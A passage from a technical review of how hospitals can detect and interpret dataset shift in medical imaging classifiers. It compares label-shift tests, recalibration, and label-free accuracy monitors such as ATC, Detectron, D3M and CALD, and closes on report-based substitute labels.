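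3. Resample the source cases, whose outcomes are known, so that their prevalence matches the estimate.
4. Compare the image features again. If they no longer differ, the verdict is "prevalence shift".
5. If the features still differ, compare the outputs again. If the outputs differed before the resampling and no longer do, the verdict is "mixed shift". Otherwise it is "covariate shift".

In the simulated shifts described earlier, the procedure correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time on average with 500 test images and 95% with 1,000. For changes in the mix of scanners or sites, the average was 89% with 500 images, or 250 exams for mammography. With 500 X-rays, it identified changes in the share of women more than 90% of the time at all but one shift level. Mixed shifts were harder to identify, and the average was 85% with 1,000 images. When both the share of women and the prevalence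 changed, the rate was 97% in one X-ray dataset and 75% in the other.

Those figures come from an extended preprint. The version that Roschewitz and colleagues published at a medical imaging conference in 2025 leaves out one of the X-ray datasets. With 500 images, its averages are 91% for prevalence shifts, 87% for covariate shifts and 75% for a combined change in sex mix and prevalence. It also corrects the preprint's definition of prevalence shift to say that P(X|Y) stays fixed. Roschewitz and colleagues called the earlier wording a typo in their reply to a reviewer.

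The verdict is "prevalence shift" whenever the second feature comparison fails to reject, so it may only mean that the test lacked power. In the same experiments, feature tests missed more than half of the prevalence changes even before any resampling, so they could easily miss another difference of similar size that remained afterwards. The risk is greatest with small samples, and it matters because this is the verdict that could lead a hospital to recalibrate.

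### What "covariate shift" means as a verdict

A verdict of "covariate shift" means that the images differ in a way that a change in prevalence doesn't explain. It doesn't establish whether P(Y|X) has changed.

In the earlier example, dense opacities rose from 50 to 110 per 1,000 and faint ones fell by the same number. If the classifier distinguishes only opaque from clear, its outputs haven't changed, so the estimated prevalence is still 10% and resampling has no effect. The features still differ, so the verdict is "covariate shift". One explanation is a new mix of patients in which 80% of those with dense opacities are still ill, which is a covariate shift. Another is a new scanner that renders half of the faint opacities as dense. P(ill|dense) then falls from 0.80 to 0.55, because only 60 of the 110 patients in the dense group are ill. The verdict is the same in both cases because the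 images are the same.

The experiments could not have detected this problem. Roschewitz and colleagues created every shift by resampling existing cases by sex, scanner, site or label, and each image kept its original label. They counted a verdict as correct if it matched the variable they had resampled. "P(Y|X) has changed" was not an available answer in any experiment, so the 89% doesn't show how the procedure behaves when P(Y|X) changes. P(Y|X) may also have changed in some of the experiments. The retinal "sites" are three public datasets from the United States, India and France, probably with different graders. If the graders applied different standards, changing the mix of sites also changed P(Y|X), unless the site could be identified from each image.

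"Mixed shift" is also hard to interpret. The next table returns to the case where 31% of images are opaque. It assumes that the classifier reports only "ill" or "healthy" and that there are enough images to detect any difference in features. In the last row, a detector fault makes the clear images of 140 healthy patients look faintly opaque.

| Per 1,000 patients | Dense | Faint | Clear | Actually ill | Verdict |
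|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source resampled to 30% ill | 128 | 182 | 690 | 300 | |
| Outbreak | 128 | 182 | 690 | 300 | prevalence shift |
| Referrals | 91 | 219 | 690 | 163 | mixed shift |
| Faulty detector | 50 | 260 | 690 | 100 | mixed shift |

The procedure classifies the outbreak correctly. It classifies the referrals as "mixed", although they are a pure covariate shift. This happens because step 2 sets the prevalence to reproduce 31% opaque images, so the outputs match after resampling. The faulty detector is also classified as "mixed" for the same reason, although the prevalence hasn't changed. The real procedure compares output probabilities, which contain more information than a yes or no, but it still starts from the prevalence that best accounts for them. The experiments on sex mix were an easier case because changing the share of women hardly affected the X-ray models' outputs.

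### The cost of the wrong correction

If a hospital accepts that it has a prevalence shift, it can recalibrate its model without retraining it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of illness for every image by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

where π₀ is the source prevalence. Going from 10% to 30% multiplies the odds by 3.86, which gives the correct probabilities for the outbreak. The next table shows what happens when the hospital applies the same correction to the other two cases. The error rates are for a rule that picks the more probable diagnosis.

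| Per 1,000 patients | Actually ill | Model expects, uncorrected | Model expects, corrected | Error rate, uncorrected | Error rate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak | 300 | 163 | 300 | 30% | 13% |
| Referrals | 163 | 163 | 300 | 16% | 18% |
| Faulty detector | 100 | 163 | 300 | 10% | 25% |

In the outbreak, the correction more than halves the error rate. For the referrals it damages probabilities that were exactly right, and the model now expects almost twice as many ill patients as there are. With the faulty detector the uncorrected model was already too pessimistic, and the correction makes it much worse. (The uncorrected model calls every patient healthy under this rule, so its low error rate in the last row is no recommendation. A clinic that worries more about missed illness would use a lower threshold, and the corrected probabilities would then send far more healthy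 patients for further tests.)

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the benefit of recalibration when label shift holds. They trained classifiers for 30 medical imaging tasks and ensured label shift by sampling the deployment sets by class, with one class up to ten times as common as another. Recalibrating to the deployment prevalence kept the calibration error close to zero. On the 24 tasks with two classes, it also reduced the average loss from decisions by 25% compared with no recalibration. Users of their workflow must verify that the disease causes the image's appearance, but the workflow does not cover changes in scanners or in how the disease looks. Its last step is validation on data from the new hospital, which they call indispensable.

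Godau and colleagues allow the prevalence to come from medical records or epidemiological studies instead of the images. But the correction can still be wrong even if the prevalence is right. If the hospital with the new referrals learned that 16% of its patients were ill and recalibrated to that figure, its estimate of P(ill|opaque) would become 0.61, while the true value would still be 0.47.

Lipton and colleagues are more relaxed about the label shift assumption, describing their method as "one of the first things to try" even when the assumption doesn't hold. For occasional shifts, they suggest correcting only after a test has detected a change. This avoids an unnecessary correction at a hospital where nothing has changed, but it doesn't prevent a wrong one in the last two rows of the table, where the images have changed. A goodness-of-fit test on the dense and faint opacities would reject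 label shift in both of those rows if there were enough images, so it should come before any correction. It is less clear how much the full identification procedure helps in practice. One of the conference reviewers noted that Roschewitz and colleagues had not tested any correction methods, so they had not shown that knowing the type of shift improves predictions.

### When both kinds of shift happen at once

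The test relies on a prevalence estimate that is based on the assumption of pure label shift. A result of "mixed shift" contradicts that assumption, so the hospital then has no reason to trust the estimate.

Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies a precise version of mixed shift in which the importance weight is a product of one function of the image and one function of the outcome:

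Q(X,Y)/P(X,Y) = h(X) · g(Y)

If h is constant, this is label shift, and if g is constant, it is covariate shift. Any shift of this form is equivalent to a label shift and a covariate shift applied in either order. Tasche notes that deployment images alone do not determine such a shift uniquely. In the running example there are two outcomes, so g multiplies the odds of illness for every image by the same number r, and some h will then match whatever image frequencies the hospital observes. With 31% opaque images, r = 1 gives the referrals and r = 3.86 gives the outbreak, but r = 2 fits the images just as well, with P(ill|opaque) = 0.64 and a prevalence of 23%.

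The assumption leaves only one unknown number, so one more fact can determine it. If the hospital learns from another source that 16% of its patients are ill, only r = 1 fits, and it can conclude that P(Y|X) hasn't changed. But this conclusion depends on the shift having the assumed form. The shift caused by the faulty detector doesn't have that form, because it lowers the odds of illness for opaque images and raises them slightly for clear ones. Given the true prevalence of 10%, the same calculation gives P(ill|opaque) = 0.30 and P(ill|clear) = 0.012, while the actual values are 0.26 and 0.029.

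Other researchers restrict the shift further so that images alone might be enough. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) lets P(X|Y) change, but only by a factor h(X) that is the same for every outcome. A scanner that made a certain texture twice as common in both ill and healthy patients would fit this assumption, but one that clouded only images of healthy lungs would not.

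Sparse joint shift instead limits how many input features may change along with the outcome. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* proves that unlabelled data then identify the whole joint distribution, provided the features whose conditional distribution stays the same still differ enough between outcomes. This condition can fail if more than half of the features are allowed to shift. Pure label shift and *sparse covariate shift* are both special cases of sparse joint shift. In sparse covariate shift, only the distribution of a few features changes, and the distribution of everything else given those features stays the same.

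Within this family, unlabelled data can tell label shift from covariate shift. Suppose a hospital records age as well as opacity. In the source, 24% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have opaque images, and half of the patients are older, so the overall share is 17%. The hospital then starts to see more opaque images. If the only change is that 80% of patients are now older, the overall share rises to about 21%, but the shares within the two age groups stay at 24% and 10%. If instead illness has become more common and everything else about ill and healthy patients is as before, the shares within the age groups normally rise too.

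Sparse covariate shift can be tested this way because, unlike ordinary covariate shift, it restricts the data. The test would still miss a changed reporting guideline. In practice, the original estimation algorithms could also fail to find the best solution because of inconsistencies that *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) identifies.

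## Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A hospital whose images have changed usually wants to know whether its classifier still works. Several methods address this using source cases with known outcomes and deployment images without outcomes. Some estimate the error rate, and others only signal when it seems to have risen. None of them can be right under every kind of shift, because the same images are compatible with different error rates. Each method therefore needs an assumption about how outcomes relate to images, often one other than invariance of P(Y|X).

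### Weighting the source errors

Importance weighting estimates the deployment error as a weighted average over the n source cases:

estimated error = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · eᵢ, where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

Here eᵢ is 1 if the classifier is wrong about case i and 0 if it is right. For real images nobody knows the two densities, but a domain classifier can estimate their ratio. If a team trains one on equal numbers of source and deployment images, an image with an estimated 75% probability of coming from deployment gets a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3.

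When the share of opaque X-rays rises from 17% to 31%, the estimate is 18%. That is correct for the new referrals, but too high for the outbreak, where the true figure is 13%, and too low for the faulty detector, where it is 26%. Garg and colleagues point out that under label shift one can instead weight each case by Q(y)/P(y), which gives the correct 13% for the outbreak. The hospital therefore has to decide which kind of shift to assume before it calculates an estimate.

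If deployment includes kinds of image that are absent from the source, support overlap fails and the estimate applies only to the kinds found in both. A domain classifier that separates source from deployment images almost perfectly is a warning sign of this problem.

Thin overlap between source and deployment images makes the estimate unreliable even when invariance holds. Suppose one kind of image makes up 0.1% of a source archive of 10,000 patients and 10% of deployment. The ten source patients with such images each get a weight of 100 and together account for a tenth of the total weight. Each one the classifier gets wrong adds 1 percentage point to the estimated error rate. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of this problem. Here it is about 925, so the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 925 labeled cases drawn from deployment.

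### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that needs no density ratio. **Average thresholded confidence** (ATC) uses a score s(x) for how confident the classifier is about an image, such as the highest probability it gives to any diagnosis. The method has two steps:

1. On source cases kept out of training, find the threshold t for which P(s(x) < t) = source error rate.
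2. Estimate the deployment error rate as Q(s(x) < t), the share of deployment images whose confidence falls below the same threshold.

Suppose a classifier has the following results on 1,000 source images and is then applied to 1,000 deployment images:

| Confidence | Source images | Source errors | Deployment images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 110 | 55 | 200 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 190 | 38 | 250 |
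| Above 0.9 | 700 | 17 | 550 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | 1,000 |

The source error rate is 11%, and 11% of source images have a confidence below 0.7, so ATC sets its threshold t to 0.7. In deployment, 20% of images fall below 0.7, so ATC estimates an error rate of 20%. The images below the threshold need not be the ones the classifier gets wrong, and in the source it misclassifies only half of them.

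Invariance alone does not make this estimate correct. If the error rate within each confidence band stays the same, the deployment images produce 100, 50 and about 13 errors, for a true rate of 16%. ATC instead depends on the threshold fitted on the source also matching the error rate in deployment. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that deployment in principle has its own threshold, and report as an empirical finding that the source threshold works. It may work because networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar images. If errors become somewhat more common within each band, the true rate could well be close to 20%.

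Garg and colleagues tested ATC on image and text datasets where the shift came from artificial corruptions, newly collected versions of old test sets, or new subpopulations. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Some of those methods needed a classifier that stayed calibrated in deployment, and others needed outcomes from several other populations to estimate how accuracy varies with the size of a shift.

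Like any statistic computed from images alone, the ATC estimate stays the same if only P(Y|X) changes.

### Confidence on pathology slides

In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested whether a fall in a model's confidence is a better warning of degraded performance than a change in the images. They used PathGen-CLIP, a model trained on 1.6 million pairs of pathology images and texts. It classifies a small patch of tissue by comparing it with a written description of a tumour patch and another of a normal patch.

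The patches came from Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph node slides from five hospitals. Three hospitals that used the same make of scanner served as the reference. The other two used Hamamatsu and Philips scanners. Guan and Zhou drew 20 batches of 5,000 patches from each of these two hospitals, each batch half tumour and half normal. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a random tumour patch a higher score than a random normal one.

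Every input measure flagged both hospitals. The MMD, for example, was about 25 times its usual value for batches from the reference hospitals. But the model got worse at only one of them:

| | Hamamatsu hospital | Philips hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, relative to reference batches | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence indicator | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

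By the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from the reference average relative to their normal spread, the larger change was at the hospital where the model improved slightly. The confidence indicator, by contrast, moved in the same direction as performance. For tumour probabilities pᵢ it is

confidence = (2/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − 0.5|

which is 0 if every prediction is 0.5 and 1 if every prediction is 0 or 1. A second version based on entropy gave the same pattern.

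These results are good evidence that a large change in images can be harmless, but much weaker evidence for the indicator. The 40 batches come from only two hospitals, and batches from the same hospital share many patches, so this is effectively a comparison of two cases. Guan and Zhou also treat any fall in confidence as a warning, without setting a false alarm rate. When nothing has changed, chance would produce a small fall about half the time.

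The indicator can mislead, as the example of opaque and clear X-rays shows. If the model reports the source probabilities, 0.47 for opaque images and 0.024 for clear ones, its confidence is 0.80 in the source. When 31% of images are opaque, its confidence falls to 0.67, whether the cause is the outbreak, the referrals or the faulty detector. But the error rate of the opaque/clear classifier rises by 2, 7 or 15 percentage points respectively.

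A model's accuracy can fall even when P(Y|X) is unchanged, if the model never approximated P(Y|X) well for the new images. The loss of AUC at the Hamamatsu hospital therefore does not mean that P(Y|X) changed there. A pathologist might read those slides exactly as before while the model makes more errors because of their colours.

### Learning to predict the errors

A team can train a second model to predict the classifier's errors instead of relying on the classifier's own confidence. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) do this in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train the error predictor on source cases, then use further source cases to choose a cut-off above which it flags a case as a likely error. The cut-off should catch as many errors as possible while keeping false flags below a chosen share of all flags, such as 20%. In deployment, the monitor tracks the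 share of cases flagged and raises an alarm if that share increases too much.

For a classifier, the reasoning behind the alarm is a short chain of inequalities:

Q(wrong) ≥ Q(flagged and wrong) = Q(flagged) − Q(flagged and right) ≥ Q(flagged) − P(flagged and right)

The last step assumes that false flags make up no larger a share of all cases in deployment than in the source. This replaces the assumption of invariance.

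Suppose the classifier is wrong about 110 of every 1,000 source patients. The error predictor flags 100 patients, 80 of them correctly. In deployment it flags 200 of every 1,000. If no more than 20 of these are false flags, the classifier is wrong about at least 180 patients, so its error rate has risen from 11% to at least 18%. But if the extra 100 flags come from a harmless image artefact, the true error rate may still be 11%. The flags also can't detect a new reporting standard that changes the labels but not the images.

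Invariance of P(Y|X) does not guarantee that the assumption holds. If the additional flagged patients are just like the old ones, 40 of the 200 flags are false, twice as many as the assumption allows. In this example, the errors that the predictor misses would offset the extra false flags, but in others they might not.

The real monitor subtracts a margin for sampling error, using confidence bounds that are valid at all times simultaneously. The chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore stays below a chosen limit as long as the assumption holds. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that the assumption always holds exactly. They tested how well the flags carry over to deployment on four tabular datasets, covering house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They left some kinds of cases out of the training data, such as 80% of those above the median of one feature, and gradually brought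 them back during deployment.

The error predictors predicted the size of an error poorly, explaining less than 30% of its variation even on source data, but they could still separate large errors from small ones. In deployment, false flags nearly always stayed below 25% of all flags, though they reached 40% in some cases. The flags identified between 40% and 90% of the large errors. These results are encouraging for shifts in the mix of cases. But these trials left out cases according to an input, which keeps P(Y|X) the same, so they could not show what happens when P(Y|X) changes.

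### Training a model to disagree

Disagreement methods test how firmly the source data determine the predictions on new images. Like the error bound described earlier, they look for a critic, a second model that fits the source data but disagrees with the classifier on the new images. If a critic is easy to find, the source data do not firmly determine those predictions. In Johansson and colleagues' example of two rules that agree on every source image and on no deployment image, a disagreement method should raise an alarm. The alarm would be justified even though P(Y|X) is the same in both populations, because the source data cannot distinguish the two rules.

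Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called **Detectron**. It trains a new model g to minimise

Σ over source cases of ℓ(g(x), y) + λ · Σ over new images of ℓ̃(g(x), f(x))

The first term is the usual penalty for poor predictions on source outcomes. The second penalises g for agreeing with the deployed classifier f on the new images. With N possible diagnoses,

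ℓ̃ = −[1/(N − 1)] · Σ log g(c|x), summed over every diagnosis c except the one f chose

so g does best by spreading its probability over the other diagnoses. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ to 1/(m + 1) for m new images. The reasoning is that contradicting f on all m images should be worth less than getting one more source case right.

Detectron trains up to five such models, each on the images where the earlier ones all agreed with the original classifier, and records the share of images where at least one model disagrees. It repeats the procedure on 100 batches of unused source images to measure how much disagreement is normal, and raises an alarm if the new batch's share exceeds the 95th percentile of those results. A second version instead compares the entropy of the models' averaged predictions, which measures how uncertain those predictions are.

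Ginsberg and colleagues explicitly assume that P(Y|X) is fixed. They add that covariate shift is the only kind of shift one can identify without outcomes. This claim is too strong, because one cannot tell from images alone that a shift is a covariate shift.

Detectron needs the training data and fresh training for every batch it checks. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, removed both requirements with a method called **D3M**. The last layer of its classifier is a probability distribution over possible weights instead of one fixed set. For each batch, the software draws 5,000 alternative sets of predictions from this distribution and finds the one that differs most from the classifier's average prediction:

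φ = maxₖ (share of the batch on which alternative k differs from the average prediction)

It compares φ with 1,000 values from source batches and raises an alarm if φ is unusually high.

Both papers used CIFAR-10.1 (a newly collected test set of everyday photographs), Camelyon17, and heart disease records from several hospitals. The next table gives the share of shifted batches that each method detected.

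| Dataset | Batch size | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, entropy | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 37% | 35% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 97% | 89% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 24% | 45% | 38% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 82% | 100% | 69% |
| False alarm rate | | 5% | 5% | 10% |

The D3M paper presents its results as competitive with Detectron's, but it allowed D3M twice the false alarm rate. Its Detectron figures are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published for a 5% rate, and it leaves out the stronger entropy version of Detectron. The team also tuned D3M's settings on the harmful shifts it was meant to detect, which a hospital could not do in advance. With 200 cases per batch, D3M detected at least 99% of shifted batches on all three datasets, so its main drawback is that it needs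 more images.

D3M also did well on hospital records from over 200,000 patients, where the model predicted death within 14 days. D3M raised few alarms over several years in which the model's performance hardly changed, but it did raise them when a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was used on many patients over 85.

Whether a shift is harmful depends on the model as well as the images. The Camelyon17 batches in the D3M experiments came from the fifth hospital, which used the Philips scanner, and the paper counts that shift as harmful. But PathGen-CLIP improved slightly at the same hospital.

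### What disagreement proves

D3M's guarantees, like the earlier error bound, assume that the same true labelling rule applies in both populations. If it does, and the rule is among the models the method considers, then whenever the classifier is less accurate in deployment, at least one of those models (the true rule) fits the source well and disagrees with the classifier more often in deployment than in the source.

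The D3M paper also states a converse, that a large enough rise in disagreement implies a loss of accuracy. The rise must be at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the error allowed on the source and κ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any set of images. No shift can meet this condition, because the images on which two models disagree are one such set, so the disagreement rate cannot rise by more than κ. An alarm therefore doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, even if P(Y|X) is unchanged. The alternative model may disagree with the classifier on images it classifies correctly.

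The absence of an alarm from D3M also proves little. D3M compares the highest disagreement found in deployment with the highest found in the source, and these may come from different alternative models. Nguyen and colleagues show that a particular model can disagree more in deployment while the maximum stays the same or falls. In that case the test has very little power, however large the batch. They recommend using a more accurate classifier, because it leaves less room for disagreement on the source.

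### CALD and the concept-shift experiment

**CALD**, the monitor described earlier that briefly retrains a tabular model to contradict its own predictions, belongs to the same family. Viet Nguyen led the work on both CALD and D3M. CALD monitors TabPFN and TabICL, two models that read a table of cases with known outcomes and predict new rows without further training.

The retraining updates the model's final layers in 50 short steps, during which the model must also keep fitting the anchors, a set of source cases with known outcomes. These two goals conflict more on familiar data than on a shifted batch, and the conflict worsens the fit to the anchors. An unusually good fit is therefore the warning sign of a shift.

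In their CALD paper, Nguyen and colleagues used 14 datasets, including five of images and two of text. Pretrained networks such as DINOv2 and ResNet-18 converted each image to a list of features, which the tabular models TabPFN and TabICL treated as ordinary columns in a table. A hospital could do the same with X-rays, but CALD would miss any change that the features didn't capture.

Seven of the shifts were harmful, meaning that accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points. With the better of the two models for each dataset, CALD detected at least 99% of batches in six of these shifts and 71% in the seventh. Choosing the better model overstates CALD's performance, since with TabPFN alone it detected only 19% of batches on Camelyon17. CALD also raised many unnecessary alarms. On a bank marketing dataset where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, it flagged at least 98% of batches with either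 model.

The supporting theory is also limited. One theorem shows that the anchor fit separates shifted from unshifted batches when the shift is extreme, but its condition failed on all ten datasets where the team checked it. The false alarm bound given earlier doesn't apply to the main results, because the team chose the learning rate for each dataset using known shifted data. With one fixed learning rate for all datasets, average detection was almost the same, and false alarms averaged 6% to 7% in tests without a shift, within the bound of 7%.

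The most informative experiment about invariance is in an appendix. It used TabPFN with the fixed learning rate and two random seeds per dataset. The team created a concept shift by swapping the outcome labels according to a fixed rule, so that one class became another, while leaving the inputs unchanged. They created a label shift by changing how common each class was while keeping the inputs within each class the same. The table gives CALD's AUROC, which is the AUC applied to the alarm. A value of 0.5 means the monitor cannot tell shifted batches from unshifted ones, and 1 means it always can.

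| Dataset | Inputs | No shift | Label shift | Concept shift | Accuracy change under concept shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | table | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.51 | −64.9 |
| Bank Marketing | table | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | −82.7 |
| Camelyon17 | image features | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.55 | −91.3 |
| Covertype | table | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.79 | −87.2 |
| Credit Default | table | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.56 | −66.5 |
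| Diabetes Readmission | table | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.54 | −77.3 |
| Folktables | table | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 | −61.4 |
| PACS | image features | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.57 | −96.7 |
| UCI Heart | table | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.87 | −52.2 |
| Waterbirds | image features | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.56 | −98.2 |

On nine of the ten datasets, the detection AUROC under concept shift stayed within 0.03 of its value without any shift, while accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. The exception was Covertype, a forest dataset, where the AUROC was 0.79. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to how they sampled the batches, which slightly changed the inputs as well. UCI Heart is hard to interpret because its AUROC was already 0.88 without a shift.

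This result was almost inevitable because the monitor never uses the swapped labels, but it shows how large a failure the monitor can miss. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, the swap made nearly every correct prediction wrong without affecting the alarm. By contrast, the label shifts barely affected accuracy, yet CALD detected them strongly on seven datasets. It missed them on Bank Marketing and Diabetes Readmission, where the classes have such similar inputs that changing their proportions hardly changes P(X).

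### What a quiet monitor and an alarm justify

How reliably an alarm indicates harm depends on how often the monitor responds to harmless shifts. In another CALD experiment, with eight harmful and seven harmless shifts, the monitor raised an alarm on 80% of harmful batches and 50% of harmless ones. If harmful and harmless shifts were equally common, 62% of alarms would indicate harm (0.80/1.30). Also requiring a fall in the model's confidence reduced the two rates to 77% and 17%, which would raise that share to 82%. This supports Guan and Zhou's suggestion to combine the two kinds of signal, though the combined monitor would miss harmful shifts on which the model was overconfident.

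With the same odds, there would still be a 22% chance that the shift was harmful if the combined monitor raised no alarm (0.23/1.06). These figures come from benchmarks with natural changes in the inputs, and a hospital's odds may be quite different.

A lack of alarms from the monitor therefore justifies continuing to use the classifier only if the hospital already has good reason to believe that outcomes still relate to images as before. In that case, a lack of alarms is some evidence that the new mix of images is not reducing accuracy, provided the batches are large enough for the monitor to have reasonable power. If the hospital has just changed its reporting guidelines, a lack of alarms is no reason to trust the classifier's old error rate.

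After an alarm, the hospital has reason to collect outcomes from recent patients, and perhaps to have a radiologist check more of the classifier's answers in the meantime. The alarm alone doesn't justify recalibrating the model, because the cause may not be label shift. If the hospital needs an error rate before the outcomes arrive, it can report the importance-weighted estimates under both covariate shift and label shift, and state the assumptions behind each. The true rate may lie outside the range between these estimates, as in the example of the faulty detector.

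## Indirect evidence: labelling records, substitute labels and earlier sites

While a hospital waits for outcomes, it can check the department's labelling records, collect substitute labels that arrive sooner than the outcome, and check whether P(Y|X) changed at sites that already have outcomes. The labelling records can show, for example, when a new reporting guideline took effect, which image monitors do not detect.

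### Records of how images and labels are produced

*Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* lists patient demographics, imaging hardware, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards among the things that can degrade a model when they change. Whether a recorded change counts against invariance depends on what Y is:

| Recorded change | Y is a radiologist's reading | Y is a biopsy or laboratory result |
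|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic criteria or report template | counts against | no direct effect, unless the laboratory's criteria changed too |
| Staff who read the images | counts against if the new staff read differently | no direct effect |
| Referral rules | little effect if readers rely on the image alone | counts against, unless referral depends on the image alone |
| Treatment | little effect if readers rely on the image alone | may count against |
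| Scanner or protocol | little effect if readers rely on the image alone | counts against, unless the source included the scanner and images reveal it |

Suppose treatment changes and more patients take antibiotics before they reach the hospital. Their X-rays may stay opaque for weeks while their cultures come back negative, so P(positive culture|opaque) falls. A radiologist would still read the images the same way.

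*Investigating the impact of structured reporting on the linguistic standardization* describes a well-documented change of this kind. In January 2016, two sections of a radiology department switched from free text to structured templates and discouraged vague words such as "prominent". Anyone who trained a model on that department's 2015 reports has good reason to doubt that labels from its 2016 reports mean the same thing, but the switch gives no reason to think that the meaning of biopsy results changed.

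Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how a team at Mayo Clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that together run over 10,000 times a week. Software tracks scanner settings and patient demographics, and sends an alert when a new scanner model appears or a measurement falls outside its previous range. In one case, the text description of a type of MRI series changed without the team's knowledge, so the routing software stopped sending those images to the algorithm that used them. The team noticed when the algorithm's weekly runs fell to zero, and learned the reason by asking the MRI technologists. A change in how radiologists worded their reports would not have stopped the algorithm or affected the scanner settings.

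A clean record supports invariance only to the extent that the record is complete. Suppose P(Y|X) changes in 10% of years, and a hospital's records capture 70% of those changes and contain no entries in years without a change. After a year with nothing on record, the probability that P(Y|X) has changed is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.90), or about 3%. If the records capture only 20% of changes, the probability is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.90), or about 8%, barely below the initial 10%. A hospital can roughly estimate its capture rate by listing past changes discovered in other ways and checking how many are in its records.

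### When a change in a substitute label means a change in P(Y|X)

A substitute label, S, is something recorded in place of the outcome Y, such as a label extracted from a report, a second reader's opinion or another model's prediction. S is often available within days, so the hospital can compare P(S|X) in source and deployment long before it can compare P(Y|X).

To see what that comparison is worth, take one kind of image, x, and let p(x) be P(ill|x). Let a(x) be the probability that S is positive for an ill patient with such an image, and b(x) the same probability for a healthy patient. Then

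P(S positive|x) = a(x) · p(x) + b(x) · [1 − p(x)] = b(x) + [a(x) − b(x)] · p(x)

If a(x) and b(x) are the same in source and deployment, subtracting one population from the other gives

change in P(S positive|x) = [a(x) − b(x)] · change in p(x)

So P(S|X) changes exactly when P(Y|X) does, provided that a(x) and b(x) differ and stay fixed for each kind of image. An unchanged overall sensitivity doesn't show that they stayed fixed, because it also depends on the mix of images. S can be quite inaccurate, since its errors only shrink the change by a known factor.

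The first condition fails when reporting habits move. In the running example, 170 of 1,000 patients have opaque X-rays, and a laboratory test would confirm that 80 of them are ill. Suppose S is whether the report mentions pneumonia, and the radiologists also see each patient's symptoms and blood tests. A new template then tells them to name pneumonia whenever they can't exclude it:

| Patients with opaque X-rays | Ill, report positive | Healthy, report positive | P(S positive\|opaque) | P(ill\|opaque) |
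|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old habit | 72 of 80 | 18 of 90 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| New template | 76 of 80 | 45 of 90 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

The share of positive reports rises from 0.53 to 0.71 although the disease hasn't changed. A hospital that still used the old values, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, would calculate P(ill|opaque) as (0.71 − 0.2)/0.7, or 0.73, and conclude that P(Y|X) had changed a great deal. A real change can also be missed. If P(ill|opaque) fell to 0.20 while radiologists began to mention pneumonia for 44% of healthy patients with opaque images, the share of positive reports would stay at 0.53.

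Changes of this size do happen. *Reporting frequency of radiology findings increases after introducing visual rating scales* compares CT reports on patients with suspected cognitive impairment before (111 patients) and after (125 patients of similar age) a department introduced a new template. The share of reports that mentioned atrophy of the medial temporal lobe, shrinkage associated with Alzheimer's disease, rose from 29% to 76%. The true positive rate for this atrophy, which is a(x) averaged over the images, rose from 10% to 55%. If 40% of patients in both groups had atrophy and there were no false positives, the share of positive reports would have risen from 4% to 22% with no change in the patients.

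The second condition, that a(x) and b(x) differ, fails for any label that depends on the image alone. A second model gives the same output for the same image whether or not the patient is ill, so a(x) = b(x), and a change in p(x) has no effect on P(S|X). The same is true of a second radiologist who sees only the image, if Y is a laboratory result. Within a broad category such as "opaque", the second model may well be positive more often for ill patients than for healthy ones, but any change in its output would come from a different mix of images within the category. A report can be more informative if its author knew the patient's blood test results, though changes in reporting habits can still affect it.

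If Y is itself a radiologist's reading, a second radiologist who follows the same rules gives a new observation of Y, which is much better evidence than a substitute label.

### Report labels in radiology monitoring

According to the interviews in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, comparing an AI tool's results with radiology reports is a fairly common method of monitoring. Ten of the participants were not monitoring their tools, since many of their projects were at an early stage. Language models have made this comparison easier. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), GPT-4o extracted 98.6% of 61,488 labels correctly from reports on X-rays of the arm.

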